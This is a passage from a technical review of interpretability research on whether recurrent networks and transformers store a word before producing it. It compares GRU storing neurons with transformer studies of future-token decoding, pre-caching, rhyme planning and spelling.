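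Much of this gap may come from the methods. The GRU study selected its groups of neurons leniently, while Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient set. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used integrated gradients, as the GRU study did, to find neurons in Llama 3 that help predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each class, they initially kept the 100 most frequently selected neurons per layer, a number they chose themselves, which is 0.7 per cent of the layer.

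GPT-2 Large has over three times as many neurons as tokens in its vocabulary, so it could in principle have a neuron for every token. Recurrent networks are usually too small for this.

Single neurons can have large effects in both recurrent networks and transformers. The LSTM neurons for tense and for singular or plural subjects controlled properties that many words share. The neuron for "an" has a similarly important effect on a single word, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison. A neuron's effect is also less constrained in a transformer, because a GPT-2 neuron's activation has no upper limit, whereas a GRU neuron can't add more to a logit than the size of its output weight.

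Reading and writing are much less separate in a recurrent network, where the same number both stores a word and contributes to the logits. A transformer neuron's reading and writing vectors, by contrast, can point in quite different directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions in almost all of the neurons that are active most often, so these neurons partly cancel what they respond to.

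A transformer also computes each feed-forward neuron's activation afresh for every token, so these neurons can't hold a word until it is due, unlike the GRU's storing neurons. If a transformer prepares a word several tokens ahead, it must either keep the information in the vectors of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it, or work it out again at every step.

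## Do transformers also hold a word before they output it?

A transformer can output a requested word at the right position without holding it beforehand. If the request is "moon 3", the model can use attention to retrieve the request at each step and copy "moon" at position 3. The GRU had no access to the request after t=0, so it had to keep the word in its storing neurons and count down to the right step.

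Before the GRU study, Shen, Tai and colleagues trained a transformer on this kind of request (*Controlling Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, 2019). It read a line of a song, followed by one or more words with their positions, a rhyme and a length, and had to write the next line. On 30,000 new lines, it placed English words correctly 98.21 per cent of the time and Chinese characters 99.38 per cent. The GRU was about as accurate on English, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network stores the word or looks it up.

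Shen's master's thesis on the same system, *Acrostic Generating System* (2019), reports 98.73 per cent accuracy when the Chinese text was split into whole-word tokens and the request gave a position in words. Accuracy was far lower when the tokens were still words but the request gave a position in characters. (The thesis prints 0.7716 per cent, possibly a slip for 77.16.) The difference suggests that the model timed its output by the position of each token, which a transformer receives as part of its input, and so did not need a countdown. But neither the paper nor the thesis examines the model's neurons or attention, so looking up the request is only the most likely explanation.

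### What would show that a transformer prepares a word?

To show that a transformer stores a word in advance, researchers need to find the word inside the model before the model outputs it, because outputting the right word on time is not evidence of storage. They also have to rule out that the word was easy to guess from the text so far.

If a transformer holds information about a later word, changing that information should change the later word. It should often change the words in between too, because a line that ends in "rabbit" needs a different middle from one that ends in "green". Even if these changes occur, the model may not have computed the information specifically for the later word, because information that helps it choose the current word may happen to be useful again later.

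### Reading later words from a single vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single vector reveals about upcoming words in GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". They took the running sum at the word "in", at one layer, and tried to recover "New", "York" and "City" from it.

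Their best method copied the vector into the last position of another prompt and let GPT-J continue. That prompt consisted of ten artificial token vectors, which they trained to bring out as much information about later words as possible. At the best layer, the method recovered the word after next more than 48 per cent of the time. A guess based on how often pairs of tokens occur together was right 20.1 per cent of the time, and linear readouts scored between the two.

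Later words were easiest to recover from the middle layers of the model, while the next word was easiest to recover from the last layer. Later words were no easier to recover inside names than elsewhere, so memorised names like "New York City" are not the main reason they can be recovered.

However, when Pal and colleagues tested for "York", they also gave the model "New", the correct word in between. The 48 per cent therefore reflects information from both the vector and "New". Replacing the vector with one from an unrelated text, while still supplying "New", would show how much the original vector adds. The tests also covered only places where GPT-J had predicted the next word correctly, which probably favours predictable text.

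### Preparation or by-product?

Even a perfect readout of "York" wouldn't show that GPT-J had prepared the word. To predict "New", GPT-J probably has to represent the city, and the same information makes "York" predictable. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term "breadcrumbs" for information that helps with the present token and also with later ones. They use "pre-caching" for computation that a model does for a later token and that doesn't help with the present one. The GRU's storing neurons are a clear case of pre-caching, since holding "moon" is of little use for writing "the".

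In normal training, an error on the tenth token adjusts the computations at the tenth position and also those at earlier positions that fed into it. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustments to earlier positions, so the model learned to compute at each position only what reduced the error there. Later positions could still use the results. They called this myopic training, and measured pre-caching by how much worse the myopic model performed than the normally trained one.

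They first checked the method on an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. The model reads random numbers x and has to output:

```
y_n = sin(10 x_(n-1)) + sin(10 x_(n-2)) + ... + sin(10 x_(n-10))   with probability p
y_n = x_n                                                          otherwise
```

An extra input indicates which rule applies. Computing each sine when its number arrives is easier than computing ten at once when the sum is due. With p at 0.3, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic one and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model after the first layer, although it was not needed yet.

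The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. The smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version with no access to earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text (1.93 of 2.05), so most of what GPT-2 uses later could be breadcrumbs.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much accuracy on the next token the ordinary GPT-2 gives up to help predict later ones. They trained a second model that took the ordinary model's vectors for earlier tokens but had only the next token to predict. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

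Myopic training hurt performance more in larger models, across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models do more pre-caching. But they started these runs from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so the myopic versions had to change more than the ordinary ones. Part of the growing difference may come from the difficulty of retraining a large model on limited text.

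How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's internal vectors into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later tokens. That amount fell steadily with distance for strings from an artificial grammar but stayed comparatively high for a path-finding task, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

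### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Writing a rhyming couplet is a natural-language task in which it helps to choose a word in advance. The second line must end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, but several words usually fit, and a writer who picks one early can lead up to it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku holds a word before outputting it. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Using a transcoder with 30 million learned features, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

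They then suppressed both features and added one for "green" from another poem, at each position in turn. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases. This is close to the swap that the GRU study lacked, because it replaces one stored word with another.

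The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that the model doesn't always choose the rhyme in advance.

Several studies in 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, changed rhyme features in Qwen3 models and measured how soon the new line departed from the original. As a baseline, they produced different lines by letting the models choose words with some randomness. Changing the features altered the middle of the line more than random choice did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

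In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) propose another test of whether the middle of a line prepares for its last word. They take a finished line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove the first line of the couplet and the last word, and let the model complete the line. If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit "trick", those words should make "trick" more likely, even without a rhyme to match.

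*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to locate the rhyme information. The models completed 1,200 couplets, and the probes were used to predict the rhyme from the models' vectors. The predictions were accurate at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but considerably less accurate at every position within the second line. In smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the information at the line break was weaker or missing.

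A probe could succeed at the line break because the model has recorded the sound of the previous word, even if it hasn't chosen the next rhyme. If the information there does include the chosen rhyme, the decline after the line break is a real difference from the GRU's storing neurons, because the transformer leaves the word at the line break until it needs to output it.

### When the line break has no effect

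Jacopin repeated the test of positions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. Of 444 combinations of prompt and replacement rhyme, 247 had a clear effect, and in all of them the effective position was the final token, immediately before the rhyme.

An effect at that position can occur without planning, because a feature that favours "green" will raise the probability of "green" as the next word. Random features also had their strongest effect there, though it was much weaker. Only two of the seven combinations of model and transcoder raised the new word's probability enough to change the text, one to 0.48 and the other to 0.85.

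When Jacopin made the change at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the added word was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. The features had affected the next word. To prepare a rhyme, a feature has to influence the last word of the line without making the model output the rhyme word first.

The choice of features may explain part of this failure. Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a completed rhyme, whereas Jacopin selected features whose output vectors matched rhyming words. Jacopin's method favours features that produce a word immediately, so it could miss a plan stored in another form.

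Jacopin's last test avoids the problem by not using a transcoder. He replaced the entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models therefore seem to get the rhyme from somewhere other than the line break, probably by using attention to retrieve the earlier rhyming word when they output the rhyme.

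Jacopin says the result limits the earlier finding but doesn't refute it. Together with the Qwen3 results, it suggests that only larger models prepare rhymes at the line break. But the Anthropic study also used a far larger transcoder, so model size isn't the only difference.

Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar groups of features for types in computer code and for cooking, and found none suitable for the same test. Models may still prepare words in these areas in ways that such features don't reveal, so the rhyme results don't show how common preparation is.

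### Words that a model could write later

A newer method looks for words that a vector makes more likely at any later point. It appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models. The "Jacobian lens" estimates a vector's total effect on the output, including what it does through later layers and later tokens:

```
J      = average of  ∂(final sum at t') / ∂(sum at t)   over 1,000 texts and all t' ≥ t
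scores = softmax( W × norm( J × sum at t ) )
```

The derivative measures how a small change to the running sum at token t, in a given layer, affects the final sum at that token and each later one. W contains the output weights, and norm is the usual rescaling before the output layer. A high score for "light" means the vector tends to make the model write "light", now or later. The method also gives each word a direction in the running sum, so researchers can swap two words by exchanging the vector's components along their directions.

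In one example, the first line of a couplet was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "the morning light", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

This is what one would expect if the model writes towards a chosen ending, but it is a single couplet. The researchers made the swap at every position in the prompt, so it doesn't show where the model held the word. The direction for "light" might also favour "morning" in any text, simply because the two words often occur together. Making the same swap in a sentence that doesn't have to rhyme would test this. (The study's larger test of such swaps, with success rates of 54 to 70 per cent, used questions that take two steps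 of factual recall, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has.)

Two other experiments in the study are more directly relevant to holding a word back. In the first, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the last few layers to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

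In the second, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, added the direction for "lightning" to its vectors during the question, and asked what it noticed. It reported "lightning" at the right point in its answer, and the added direction didn't make it write the word earlier.

A transformer can thus carry one word while it writes another, as the GRU does. The GRU separates the two with its gates, while the transformer in the citrus example separates them partly by depth, with the held word in the middle layers and the current token in the last ones. Pal and colleagues also recovered later words best from the middle layers. But "orange" was there because of an instruction, and the model never had to write it, so the citrus example isn't direct evidence that a transformer holds a word it will output later.

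### Does spelling need stored letters?

The rhyme studies and the Jacobian lens work with features and directions, so they don't show which neurons hold an upcoming word. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) looks at neurons in a task closer to the GRU's, where the model receives a token such as "libert" and has to write its letters in order. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every letter right for 94.41 per cent of the tokens.

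Hiraoka and Inui used integrated gradients to rank neurons by their influence on each of the first five letters. They ablated the top 100 neurons for each position, about 0.02 per cent of the model's neurons. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two positions and more for the third and later ones. They suggest that the model gets the first letters largely from the token's embedding and relies more on context for the rest.

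The design can't show whether these neurons store the third letter until it is due. The ranking used the state immediately before each letter, so it selected neurons that help to write that letter at that step. Testing for storage would require ablating neurons while the model writes the first letter and checking whether the third letter changes.

The larger losses at later positions may also have a simpler cause. The intact models already made more mistakes there, so the same amount of damage could cause more new errors. Ablating 100 random neurons would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

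Other results in the study suggest that the model looks the letters up. The researchers trained probes to predict the next letter from each layer, and in Llama 3 their accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle of the model. In three of the four models tested, attention to the original token was strongest in the same layer as this rise. The model can apparently go back to "libert" for each letter, so it has little need to store all six in advance.

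### What carries over to modern recurrent models?

Mamba and RWKV are recent language models that use recurrence instead of standard attention. Each layer passes a fixed-size state from one token to the next, so the model can't retrieve an earlier token's vector. But as in a transformer, the layers add their outputs to a running sum at each token, and the model computes its logits from the final sum.

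Methods that need only this running sum should therefore carry over with little change. These include training a linear readout for later words, copying a vector into another prompt, and computing a Jacobian lens, none of which requires attention.

Copying the vector at a line break would test something different in a recurrent model than in a transformer. After the copy, a transformer can still use attention to retrieve the rhyme from the first line, whereas in a recurrent model the first line can affect the second only through the states that the layers carry forward. To find where a recurrent model holds a coming word, one would have to copy only part of these states, as with the neurons of a GRU.
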